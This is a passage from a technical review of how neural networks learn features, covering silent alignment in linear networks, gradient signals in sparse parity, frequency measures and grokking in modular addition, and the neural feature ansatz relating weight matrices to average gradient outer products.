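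In the linear network, the kernel becomes proportional to xᵀ(uuᵀ + I)x′ during the alignment phase and afterwards changes only in size. This kernel gives the target direction twice the weight of any other direction, as in the earlier one-unit example of rich training. The trained network makes nearly the same predictions as a kernel method that uses this final kernel from the start.

Nonlinear networks can behave the same way. When Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones, the alignment levelled off at about t = 50, but the loss and the kernel's size did not start to change until about t = 300. They saw the same order on CIFAR-10 photographs, including in a deeper convolutional network. In all these experiments they first whitened the images, transforming them so that all input directions had equal variance and were uncorrelated.

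If the inputs are not whitened and have covariance matrix Σ, small weights first turn towards Σu instead of u. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 9 and 1, and u points along (1, 1). Then Σu points along (9, 1), and its cosine with u is 0.78. The weights have to turn the rest of the way while the loss is falling. In experiments with partly whitened CIFAR-10 images, the alignment took longer to settle when the variances were more unequal, and it was still changing as the loss fell. If the cosine levels off early, it may therefore reflect the input variances and be a poor guide to how well the network will eventually align.

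In linear networks with L ≥ 3 layers, the alignment time and the time to halve the loss both grow as ε^−(L−2), so smaller initial weights no longer separate the two timescales. Alignment still came first in simulations of a three-layer network with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units. Kunin and colleagues derive a similar condition for two-layer networks. As the initial weights shrink, alignment becomes instantaneous relative to growth only if the leading term driving a unit contains exactly two weight factors, as a·w∥ does.

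Training can also reduce alignment. Xu and Ziyin solved a two-layer linear network with one-dimensional data for any starting weights, and tracked the cosine between its first-layer weights and its readout. This cosine either rises throughout training or falls throughout. If the initial output is too large, gradient flow can shrink it partly by making the two layers less aligned, so the loss and the cosine fall together.

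### A timetable for many directions

In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) worked out the timing exactly for networks with many outputs. Their network computes UVᵀx, where V holds the first-layer weights and U the readout. With whitened inputs, training depends on the data only through a matrix C, the average of yxᵀ over the training examples. Each entry of C measures how strongly one output correlates with one input. Up to a constant, the loss is half the sum of the squared entries of UVᵀ − C.

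The singular value decomposition splits C into pairs of directions, one in the input space and one in the output space. Each pair has a singular value s, which measures how strongly the two directions are correlated in the data. Training starts from U = 0 and V = √(2ρ)R, where ρ is the initialisation scale and R is a random matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1.

While the weights are small, the part of UVᵀ that corresponds to singular value s grows as ρe^(2st). If C has singular values 2 and 0.5, the first part is e^(3t) times as large as the second, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and 400 times at t = 2. This ratio does not depend on ρ, so the network's strongest directions line up with those of C in a time of order one, even when ρ is tiny.

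The size of each part does depend on ρ. It becomes comparable to 1 when ρe^(2st) = 1, which gives

t = log(1/ρ)/(2s).

With ρ = 10⁻⁸, log(1/ρ) is 18.4, so the network learns the singular value 2 at about t = 4.6 and the singular value 0.5 at about t = 18.4. At t = 9.2, the weaker part has grown ten-thousandfold but is still about 10⁻⁴. If these are the only two singular values, the first drop removes 94 per cent of the loss that a linear network can remove (4 out of 4.25). The loss then stays flat until the second drop.

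In general, the network at time t has learned the singular values above log(1/ρ)/(2t) and almost nothing of those below, as long as it has enough hidden units.

Martin and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with 500 inputs, 500 outputs, 375 hidden units and a matrix C with 275 nonzero singular values. They used a step size of 0.001 and averaged over 10 runs for each of several values of ρ, down to 10⁻⁸. They measured alignment as the distance between the input directions that UVᵀ used at time t and those it used at the end of training, which are singular directions of C. As ρ shrank, the alignment curves approached a single curve, while the loss stayed at its initial value for longer. When they divided time by log(1/ρ), the loss curves came together instead. With so many singular values, the separate drops in loss merged into a gradual decline as the network learned the largest values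 first.

Alignment is slower when singular values lie close together. If a gap g separates the leading singular values from the rest, the squared error in the leading directions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2gt). For a gap of 0.1, this bound takes until t = 15 to fall by a factor of 20. But with ρ = 10⁻⁸, the network learns singular values near 1 at about t = 9.2, so the loss can start to fall before the network has fully separated neighbouring directions.

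### Alignment with correlations in the sample

C is an average over the training examples, so these results describe alignment with the correlations in one sample. Martin and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover generalisation, which would require a further assumption about how the data arise.

Random labels show why. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with 100 whitened inputs each, and a coin toss sets each label to +1 or −1. C is a vector of length about √(100/1,000) = 0.32, and its direction is random. The network still aligns with it before the loss falls, and with ρ = 10⁻⁸ learns it at about t = 29. The mean squared error on the training set falls from 1 to about 0.9, while on new data it rises from 1 to about 1.1.

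When a network has several outputs, a strong real correlation can give C a singular value well above those from noise. The network then learns the real correlation first, and stopping training early could keep it from learning much of the noise. Martin and colleagues say that the order of learning helps generalisation only if the directions learned reflect signal rather than sampling noise.

### The first gradient in sparse parity

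Silent alignment in linear networks relies on correlations between individual input coordinates and the label. Sparse parity has no such correlations when the label depends on two or more coordinates, so the signal must come from the network's nonlinearity. Barak and colleagues found it in the population gradient, the gradient averaged over all possible inputs.

They considered one ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, with the loss −y f(x), which falls when the output agrees with the label. A gradient step changes each weight wᵢ in proportion to the average of y xᵢ H(x), where H(x) is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. With an odd number of inputs, each +1 or −1, the unit is active exactly when most inputs are +1, so H is a majority vote.

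The calculation is short for five inputs and k = 2, with the label y = x₁x₂:

1. For the relevant input x₁, y x₁ = x₁²x₂ = x₂, because x₁² = 1. The step therefore depends on how strongly a single input correlates with the majority vote.
2. For the irrelevant input x₃, y x₃ = x₁x₂x₃, so the step depends on how a product of three inputs correlates with the vote.
3. Count the vote as +1 or −1. The input x₂ decides it only when the other four inputs are tied, which has probability 6/16, so their correlation is 3/8. For x₁x₂x₃, averaging over all 32 inputs gives −1/8.
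4. H takes the values 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, which halves both numbers. A step with learning rate η adds 3η/16 to w₁ and w₂, and subtracts η/16 from each of the other three weights.

The change in the weights has a cosine of 0.93 with the target direction (1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

For general k, relevant weights depend on products of k − 1 inputs and irrelevant weights on products of k + 1. The correlation between a function and a product of inputs is one of the function's Fourier coefficients. Barak and colleagues define the Fourier gap as the difference in absolute size between the coefficients for products of k − 1 inputs and those for products of k + 1. For the majority vote with n inputs and even k, the coefficient for a relevant weight is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as that for an irrelevant one.

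The gap shrinks quickly as k grows. With 101 inputs, the coefficient for a relevant weight is about 0.08 for k = 2 and 0.0008 for k = 4. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows as one over the square of the gap, so k = 4 takes about 10,000 times as many examples as k = 2. For odd k, symmetry makes all the relevant coefficients of the majority vote zero. The units need nonzero offsets to break this symmetry.

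The effect of the gap builds up over many steps of gradient descent, even though noise hides it in any single step. With k = 2, 101 inputs and one example per step, the average push on a relevant weight is 0.04η per step, while the noise is about 0.7η. The total push grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the total noise grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. If the weights stay near their starting values, the total push exceeds the total noise after roughly 300 steps.

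Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn parity from this signal when k is even, the initial weights are ±1 and the batches are very large. Other initial weights and small batches also worked in their experiments, but the proof does not cover them.

### Accuracy lags behind the weights

Barak and colleagues solved a simplified network exactly, and their solution shows how long the delay can be. The network divides the inputs into k blocks, each containing one relevant input, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. The population gradient is then zero for every irrelevant weight. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight v obeys dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t). The table gives the result for blocks of 10,000 inputs, using a Gaussian approximation for the error.

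| Time | Relevant weight | Cosine with target in each block | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.10 | 49.97% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.32 | 49.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.71 | 34% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.00 | about 0% |

The error stays above 49 per cent for 97 per cent of the training time, while the cosine rises to more than 30 times its initial value. Barak and colleagues proved that, for k of at least 3, this share approaches 100 per cent as the blocks grow. The population value of the loss −y f(x) falls during the flat stretch, from −1 to −1,000 at t = 0.9. But individual outputs typically have a magnitude of around a million, so the change would hardly show in an ordinary batch.

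Standard networks show similar delays. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations, from single units with a sine activation to ReLU networks with 1,000 units, on parities of 2, 3 or 4 out of 10, 20 or 30 inputs. They used fresh examples at every step, in batches of 1 to 1,024. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached full accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates tried. Most error curves stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

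Three results suggest that the network does not find the right inputs by random search, although that could also produce a flat loss curve with a sudden drop. Random search would be most likely to succeed on the first try, but none of a million runs succeeded unusually early. Runs with the same initial weights finished at similar times, even when they saw different examples. Running more searches in parallel would speed up learning in proportion, but widening the network to as many as three million units did not.

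The team tracked individual weights while the loss was flat, using parities of 3 out of 50 inputs, for which there are 19,600 possible subsets. In both a single sine unit and a ReLU network with 10 units, the weights on the 3 relevant inputs gradually grew relative to the rest. The loss visibly improved only once they were larger than all the irrelevant weights.

The team also measured progress by the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This grew during the flat stretch and was clearly distinguishable from random drift. In smaller problems, they computed the Fourier gap itself by averaging over all 2ⁿ inputs. In ten runs with a sine unit, the gap was positive at the start and widened during training, which their theory does not explain.

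Flipping 49 per cent of the labels at random shrinks the population gradient to 2 per cent of its original size, but ReLU networks with 100 units still learned the 50-input task, though more slowly. In networks with 1,000 units and the activation zᵏ, the error fell steadily from the start, so an initial flat stretch isn't inevitable.

Barak and colleagues show that the number of fixed features needed to handle every possible parity grows roughly as nᵏ. These small networks therefore could not have learned the task by lazy training and had to change their features.

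### Delays with a fixed training set

When a network trains on fresh examples at every step, its training and test error fall together. Barak and colleagues also trained 100-unit ReLU networks on fixed training sets with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. At intermediate sample sizes the networks showed grokking, in which test error falls long after training error. Larger samples removed the delay, while networks with too few examples never learned the rule. Stronger weight decay allowed networks to generalise from fewer examples, but too much stopped them from learning.

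If the delay comes from useful directions growing slowly, speeding up their growth should shorten it. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests a method that rescales the hidden layer's gradient so that all its principal directions progress at the same rate. The method shortened the long plateau in test error that ordinary gradient descent went through on parities of 2 out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50 inputs.

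The amount of data needed also depends on how the network treats individual input coordinates. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) studies networks trained with added noise, whose test error on sparse parity drops sharply once the training set is large enough. A theory that replaces the interactions between units with an average predicts roughly when learning starts, but the drop it predicts is too gradual and occurs at the wrong training set size. With one extra quantity for each input coordinate, the theory reproduces the position and sharpness of the drop. It also explains why moderate noise reduced the number of examples needed.

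### Forecasting a fall in loss

Plotting the relevant weights in sparse parity requires knowing which inputs are relevant, as does computing the Fourier gap, which is defined in terms of the correct subset. When the relevant inputs are known, a steadily rising overlap is good evidence in these settings that a flat loss will later fall.

Kernel–target alignment and alignment with C need only the training data, so they can be used to forecast a fall in training loss, but they also rise when the labels are random. The largest weight change can be computed for any network. It can show that the weights keep moving, but not whether the network is moving towards a useful feature.

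*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives an example in which early weight movement is misleading. The true label is a parity of two features, and the inputs also contain a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label but is not part of the true rule. The paper proves that, early in training, every hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its readout weight, so all the units push the output towards the label that the shortcut predicts. The weights move consistently at this stage, and only a comparison with the true directions would show that the network is learning the shortcut first.

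## Frequency structure in networks that learn modular addition

Different networks can use different frequencies to add modulo p. Researchers therefore measure whether each unit's weights concentrate on any small set of frequencies, and whether the network's answers depend on those frequencies.

### How waves add two numbers

A network trained on this task gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit. For a frequency k, let θ = 2πk/p. The score cos(θ(a + b − c)) reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder. The cosine and sine addition formulas build this score from separate waves in a, b and c:

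cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

sin θ(a + b) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

cos θ(a + b − c) = cos θ(a + b) cos θc + sin θ(a + b) sin θc

The hidden layers have to produce the products of waves in a and b. The last line is then a weighted sum of two known quantities, so a readout with weights cos θc and sin θc can compute it. For p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
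|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to rank the correct answer first, but the lead can be small. With p = 113 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the two nearest wrong answers score 0.998. Different wrong answers score highly at different frequencies, so adding the scores across frequencies widens the lead. With all 56 frequencies, the correct answer scores 56 and every other answer scores −0.5.

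Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that carry out this calculation in a two-layer network whose hidden units square their input. A unit has weights cos(θa + α) for a, cos(θb + β) for b and cos(θc + γ) for the answer c, where α, β and γ are offsets called phases. Writing A = θa + α and B = θb + β, its activation is

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

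Only cos(A + B) depends on the sum a + b. Multiplying it by the output weight gives ½ cos(θ(a + b − c) + α + β − γ) plus a second cosine. If γ = α + β, the phases in the first term cancel, so that term adds up across units. The other terms keep random phases and largely cancel when there are many units. In the networks that Gromov trained, the phases approximately satisfied γ = α + β.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed networks that use the same weights for a and b, so that α = β and γ = 2α. They proved that the logits have false peaks at 2a and 2b, even when the phases are evenly spread and every frequency is present. These peaks are half as high as the correct one, so the prediction is still right.

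### Measuring concentration on a few frequencies

Any list of p weights is a sum of waves: a constant, plus a sine and a cosine at each frequency. The discrete Fourier transform finds the size of each component. Squaring the sizes and dividing by their total gives each component's share of the power, sᵥ. Gromov's inverse participation ratio for one unit is

IPR = Σᵥ sᵥ²,

and the score for a layer is the mean over its units.

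With p = 113 there are 113 components. The ratio is 113 × (1/113)² ≈ 0.009 if they share the power evenly, and 1 if one component has all of it. A unit whose weights form a single wave can still have a ratio below 1, because a wave with phase α splits its power between a cosine and a sine in the proportions cos²α and sin²α. At 45 degrees each has half the power, and the ratio is 0.5.

The score also depends on the form of the Fourier transform. The complex form splits a wave's power equally between the frequencies k and p − k, so a wave with a single frequency scores 0.5 whatever its phase. Some researchers first combine the sine and cosine power at each frequency, and the same wave then scores 1. Random weights score higher than weights with evenly spread power, because chance makes some components larger than others.

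| Measure, for p = 113 | Even power | Random Gaussian weights | One clean wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR, complex transform | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.5 |
| IPR, separate sines and cosines | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.5 to 1 |
| IPR, sine and cosine power combined | 0.018 | 0.035 | 1 |
| Share of the strongest frequency | 0.018 | 0.08 | 1 |

These values are for the weights on one of the two input numbers. If the weights on each number have equal power, transforming the two sets separately and pooling the components halves the values in the first three rows.

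*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of the strongest frequency, which is 1 for a clean wave. The inverse participation ratio used by He and colleagues is written as a ratio of two norms, algebraically equivalent to Gromov's formula, but their Fourier basis has separate sines and cosines. A score of 0.5 could therefore describe a perfect unit in one paper and a mediocre one in another.

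*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) used Gromov's formula to compare networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily. All were two-layer ReLU networks trained on 70 per cent of the pairs for p = 113. They differed only in the size of their initial weights, and large initial weights produced grokking. The mean ratio was 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the steadily trained ones, both far above the random level. The paper took values near 0.5 as a sign that each unit mainly handles the sine and cosine of one frequency. Both kinds of network reached full test accuracy, so the small gap between the two means does not reflect a difference in generalisation. The gap disappeared with larger training batches.

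### Testing whether the network uses its frequencies

A frequency can be present in the weights without affecting the answers. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports an example in a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the input pairs for addition modulo 113. The weights that encode the input numbers had substantial power at six frequencies, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

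The team split the logits for all 12,769 pairs (a, b) into waves in a and b. To identify the frequencies that mattered, they deleted some of the waves and recalculated the loss. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the other components were slightly harmful.

They turned these deletions into two measures that can follow a network through training:

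- **Restricted loss** keeps only the parts of the logits that vary with a + b at the key frequencies, along with the constant. It is low if those waves alone give the right answers.
- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies and keeps the rest, using the training pairs only. It is low if the network can still recall its training examples without the waves.

The excluded loss distinguishes a lookup table from a network that relies on waves at five particular frequencies. Removing those frequencies has little effect on a lookup table, which spreads its power over many frequencies, but it makes a network that relies on them fail even on the pairs it trained on.

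The restricted loss can fall long before the test loss does. Suppose the waves put the correct answer's logit 10 above the others, while memorised examples add random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 to every logit for an unseen pair. The largest of the 112 random amounts on the wrong answers is typically about 13, so a wrong answer usually has the highest logit. Once training cuts the standard deviation to 2, the largest is about 5 and the correct answer nearly always has the highest logit. The restricted loss removes most of this noise, so it shows the waves improving as it happens. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) also attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which hampers the general one until late in training.

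Both measures require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the fully trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures this way and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures therefore explain a rise in accuracy after it has happened. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when such a rise will occur.

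Deleting part of a network often harms it, so a deletion test needs a control. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) ranked the 15 frequencies for p = 31 by their power in the first-layer weights. They then kept or removed the strongest frequencies and compared the results with keeping or removing frequencies chosen at random. They trained one set of networks with the standard optimiser Adam. For the other set, they rescaled the gradients so that every unit in the first hidden layer received a gradient of the same size.

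| Test accuracy after the change | Adam | Adam with equalised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 6 strongest frequencies | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Keep 6 random frequencies | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Remove the 6 strongest frequencies | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Remove 6 random frequencies | 0.62 | 0.71 |

In both cases the strongest frequencies matter more than random ones, so a frequency's power in the weights is a guide to how much the network uses it. But removing six random frequencies still reduces the Adam network's accuracy by more than a third. Without this control, a loss of that size after removing the strongest frequencies would look like evidence that the network relies on those frequencies in particular.

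Equalising the gradients also made individual units more selective. The average share of a unit's power at its strongest frequency rose from 0.667 to 0.884, compared with about 0.17 for random weights. The network as a whole, however, came to depend on more frequencies, and its test accuracy fell slightly, from 0.998 to 0.976.

### The measures during grokking

Nanda and colleagues divided the training of their transformer into three phases. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent early, but test accuracy approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

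| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually switches from using its lookup table to using waves, even on the training pairs, but this switch is not visible in its accuracy. During cleanup, weight decay removes the rest of the lookup table. The weights become much more concentrated on a few frequencies only in this last phase, so a concentration score would have shown the change later than the restricted loss did.

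The inverse participation ratio also lagged behind test accuracy in Gromov's two-layer networks. It rose slowly from the start of training, began to speed up around the time of grokking, and grew fastest after test accuracy had reached 100 per cent. It then levelled off below the value for the exact solution. Manning-Coe and colleagues likewise saw the ratio rise during the plateau and keep rising well after accuracy had stopped improving. The ratio can therefore be rising when a network is about to generalise or long after it has done so.

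He and colleagues describe the process differently, using networks with 512 ReLU units, p = 23 and 75 per cent of the pairs for training. They tracked the inverse participation ratio together with a measure of phase alignment, |sin(2α − γ)|, which is zero when a unit obeys the phase rule. They found three stages:

1. The network memorises its training pairs. All the frequencies in a unit grow, but at different speeds.
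2. The strongest frequency in each unit keeps growing while weight decay trims the others, and the test loss drops sharply.
3. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100 per cent.

In both accounts weight decay removes unhelpful components, but they differ on how the size of the weights changes. In the transformer the total squared weight already falls during circuit formation, whereas in He and colleagues' networks the weights still grow as the test loss drops. Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking. Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without some form of regularisation, but Gromov's networks did, using plain gradient descent on about half the pairs with squared error. The waves grow in all three studies.

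Delayed generalisation does not always come with hidden progress. Manning-Coe and colleagues also trained networks to classify simulated magnets as ordered or disordered, a task that depends on the magnet's energy. After training, the networks had units whose output correlated closely with the energy, but this correlation stayed roughly constant during the plateau.

### Activations that change under a flat training loss

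The Fourier fraction measures frequency structure in activations instead of weights. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, compute it from a table of every hidden unit's activation on all p² pairs:

1. Subtract each unit's mean activation.
2. Average what remains over all pairs with the same sum modulo p. This keeps only the part of the activation that depends on a + b.
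3. Divide the total squared size of this part by the total squared size from step 1.

The result is 1 if every unit depends only on a + b, and 0 if every activation is a function of a plus a function of b. Unstructured activations would average 1/(p + 1), or about 0.03 for p = 31.

Even a very good network can have a Fourier fraction far below 1. In Gromov's formula for a squaring unit, the terms ½ cos 2A and ½ cos 2B each have variance 1/8, while cos(A + B) and cos(A − B) each have variance 1/2. Only cos(A + B) depends on the sum, so the Fourier fraction is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that the network with the largest possible margin between right and wrong answers, under a certain norm, also has a Fourier fraction of 0.4.

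The measure was used to test whether features can improve while the training loss stays flat. This is possible because a classifier can get every training example right and still have a positive loss, since cross-entropy also depends on confidence. The update rule moves the weights by steps of fixed length, so the weights can keep changing while the loss stays flat.

In 20 runs with p = 31, a single hidden layer and 80 per cent of the pairs used for training, the networks classified every training pair correctly from update 4,500 to update 12,000, a window fixed beforehand. Over this window, the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, while accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 per cent and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. A new readout fitted to the same activations reached 90 per cent accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's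 own readout, which fits the view that the hidden layer and the readout learn at different speeds. In one-block transformers, the training loss rose as held-out accuracy approached 100 per cent.

The flat loss depends on the training method. When the researchers replaced the hidden-layer update in deeper networks with an ordinary normalised gradient, the networks still generalised but their loss kept falling.

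### High scores without generalisation, and the reverse

Networks that have only memorised usually lack frequency structure. Gromov saw no periodic pattern in the weights when his networks first overfitted, and Nanda and colleagues' transformer did not use its key frequencies during memorisation. On this task, a score near the random level in a network with perfect training accuracy therefore suggests that the network has only memorised the training data.

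An intermediate concentration score shows that training has begun to select frequencies, but the network may still be unable to add. He et al. describe the memorising stage of their networks as a "perturbed Fourier solution" that overfits. The waves that will later solve the task are already growing, but other frequencies in the same units help to fit the training pairs and cause errors on new ones.

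Test accuracy can mislead at this stage. These networks use the same weights for a and b, so they give the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a). A network that has memorised one order therefore gets the other right, even if it is in the test set. With 75 per cent of the pairs in training, networks can answer roughly 70 per cent of the test pairs this way. Only pairs whose mirror image was also unseen test whether a network can add, and He and colleagues found that the networks failed completely on these.

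Even full concentration does not guarantee high accuracy. If every output phase γ in Gromov's exact solution is replaced with a random one, each unit's weights are still single-frequency waves, so the inverse participation ratio does not change. But the useful terms no longer add up across units, and accuracy falls to about chance. The phase measure of He and colleagues and the restricted loss would both detect this problem.

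A high Fourier fraction likewise does not guarantee that the activations support correct predictions. A layer whose units all compute cos θ(a + b) has a Fourier fraction of 1, the maximum, but its activations are the same for a sum s and for p − s, because both have the same cosine. Any readout would therefore be right only about half the time. For this reason, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fit a new readout as well as measuring the Fourier fraction.

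Some networks generalise despite low scores on measures of frequency structure. Manning-Coe and colleagues combined small initial weights with a tenfold increase in weight decay. Removing 95 per cent of the resulting networks' weights could lower accuracy by only 5 per cent. These networks solved the task, even though their mean inverse participation ratio was nearly ten times lower than the other networks'. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan proved that, from specially constructed starting weights, a network can reach almost perfect held-out accuracy while its Fourier fraction stays of order 1/p.

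A network can also memorise and generalise at the same time. Wang and colleagues gave random labels to 10 per cent of the training pairs and varied the weight decay. Without weight decay, the network fitted both the true and the random labels and failed on the test pairs. With a little weight decay, it still fitted the random labels but was almost perfect on the test pairs. With more, it generalised and no longer fitted the random labels.

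Sager and colleagues trained networks with learning rules that never grokked, including feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights, and sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. These networks fitted the training pairs but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. They kept large weights in directions that do not affect the training outputs, with average norms of 26 to 135, compared with 5 to 9 for the rules that grokked. Among networks trained with the same rule, however, this norm did not predict which would generalise.

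### Does the measure presuppose the solution?

All these measures use a Fourier transform because researchers already know that waves solve the task. *A Toy Model of Universality* calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task", and Nanda and colleagues say the same of their own measures. The measures can fail even on closely related tasks. Gromov's exact solution for a² + b² modulo p has input weights cos(θa² + α), which are waves in a² instead of a. For p = 113, an ordinary Fourier transform over a spreads the power of these weights so widely that the inverse participation ratio is only about 0.013. This is slightly less than for random weights, so by this measure a network that solves the task perfectly would appear to have learned nothing.

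Wang and colleagues reply to this objection by deriving the waves from the training data. They assume small weights and an activation function with a quadratic part. In the complete table of sums, fixing a = x makes the label equal to b shifted by x. The leading part of the gradient then depends on the data only through these shifts. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so the waves are eigenvectors of every shift.

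Written in terms of waves, the equations for one hidden unit separate into an independent set for each frequency. If u, v and w are the amplitudes of that frequency in the unit's weights on a, on b and on the answer, then, once the phases are aligned,

du/dt ≈ Cvw − λu,

with matching equations for v and w, where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. Each amplitude grows in proportion to the product of the other two, which gives the strongest frequency a large advantage. Suppose C = 1, there is no decay, and all three amplitudes start at 0.02 for one frequency and 0.01 for another. When the stronger frequency reaches 1, the weaker one is still only at about 0.02. Weight decay also shrinks units in which no frequency starts strongly enough. He and colleagues had already explained how one frequency wins this competition within a unit, but they assumed the Fourier basis from the start.

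The same method can suggest a basis for other tasks. Wang and colleagues applied it to XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. For the numbers 0 to 63, the shared eigenvectors are patterns of +1 and −1, and each pattern represents the parity of some of the six binary digits. As predicted, units that each concentrated on a single pattern appeared during training, and their number rose with test accuracy.

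The derivation describes the dominant part of the gradient, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it holds throughout training. In a small test with p = 7, about half of the units in the real network developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93 per cent of those units. The method also needs a task whose data have shared eigenvectors. When these exist, the method gives researchers a basis that they did not choose by looking at the solution, but they still need deletion tests and unseen pairs to check whether a network uses that basis correctly.

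## Agreement between a layer's weights and the function's sensitivity to its inputs

When the target directions are unknown, as with photographs or medical records, researchers can compare two matrices taken from the network. One shows which input directions a layer amplifies, and the other shows which ones change the network's output most.

### The neural feature matrix and the AGOP

If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, its neural feature matrix is WᵀW. For a unit vector v, vᵀWᵀWv equals |Wv|², the square of the factor by which the layer stretches v.

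The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, comes from the function f that the whole network computes:

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The gradient here is with respect to the input, not the weights, and the average is over the n training examples. For the same direction v, vᵀ(AGOP)v is the mean squared slope of f along v. For a deeper layer, the layer's own input h replaces x. If the network has several outputs, the AGOP is the sum of their matrices.

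Suppose a network has two linear hidden units with weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) and readout weights 1 and 0. The layer's neural feature matrix has diagonal entries 4 and 1. The network computes f(x) = 2x₁, so the AGOP has diagonal entries 4 and 0. The second entries differ because the second hidden unit computes x₂ but has a readout weight of 0, so x₂ doesn't affect the output.

Cosine similarity compares the two matrices as if each were one long list of entries. It runs from 0 to 1 because neither matrix has negative eigenvalues. In this example it is 0.97, even though the matrices differ on x₂. Some papers use the Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each matrix's mean entry.

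The AGOP can reveal target directions that nobody specified. If the true function is a multi-index function g(Ux), its gradient is Uᵀ∇g, which always lies in the index space. A network that reproduces the function and its slopes therefore has an AGOP concentrated on the index space. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, give an example with standard normal inputs and the target

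y = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁.

The slope along x₁ is x₂ + x₅, whose mean square is 2. In the true function's AGOP, the block for the five relevant inputs has 2 on the diagonal and 0 or 1 off it, and every entry outside that block is 0. After training, both the network's AGOP and its neural feature matrix resembled this matrix.

### The neural feature ansatz

The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that, in a trained network,

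WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)^α

for some α > 0. (An ansatz is an assumed form for a solution. Raising a matrix like the AGOP to the power α keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power.) It comes from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, a paper that appeared in *Science* in 2024. The 2022 version used α = 1, while later work usually takes the square root, α = 1/2.

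The main test used 121 tabular classification tasks. For each one, the team trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units, and subtracted the initial weights from the final ones before computing WᵀW. The median correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was above 0.85, and the trained matrices were consistently more similar to the AGOP than to their initial values. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.97 and 0.998. Later experiments extended the test to convolutional networks and transformers.

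These matrices can show which pixels a network uses. In one experiment, a network learned to detect lipstick with 90.8 per cent accuracy, but both matrices highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered the accuracy by only 3.7 per cent, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27 per cent.

In another experiment, the team added a small star to photographs of trucks and aeroplanes, and the star's colour indicated the label. The network relied on the star alone and learned almost nothing about trucks or aeroplanes, yet the ansatz held. Agreement between the matrices therefore doesn't show that a feature will still work if the data change.

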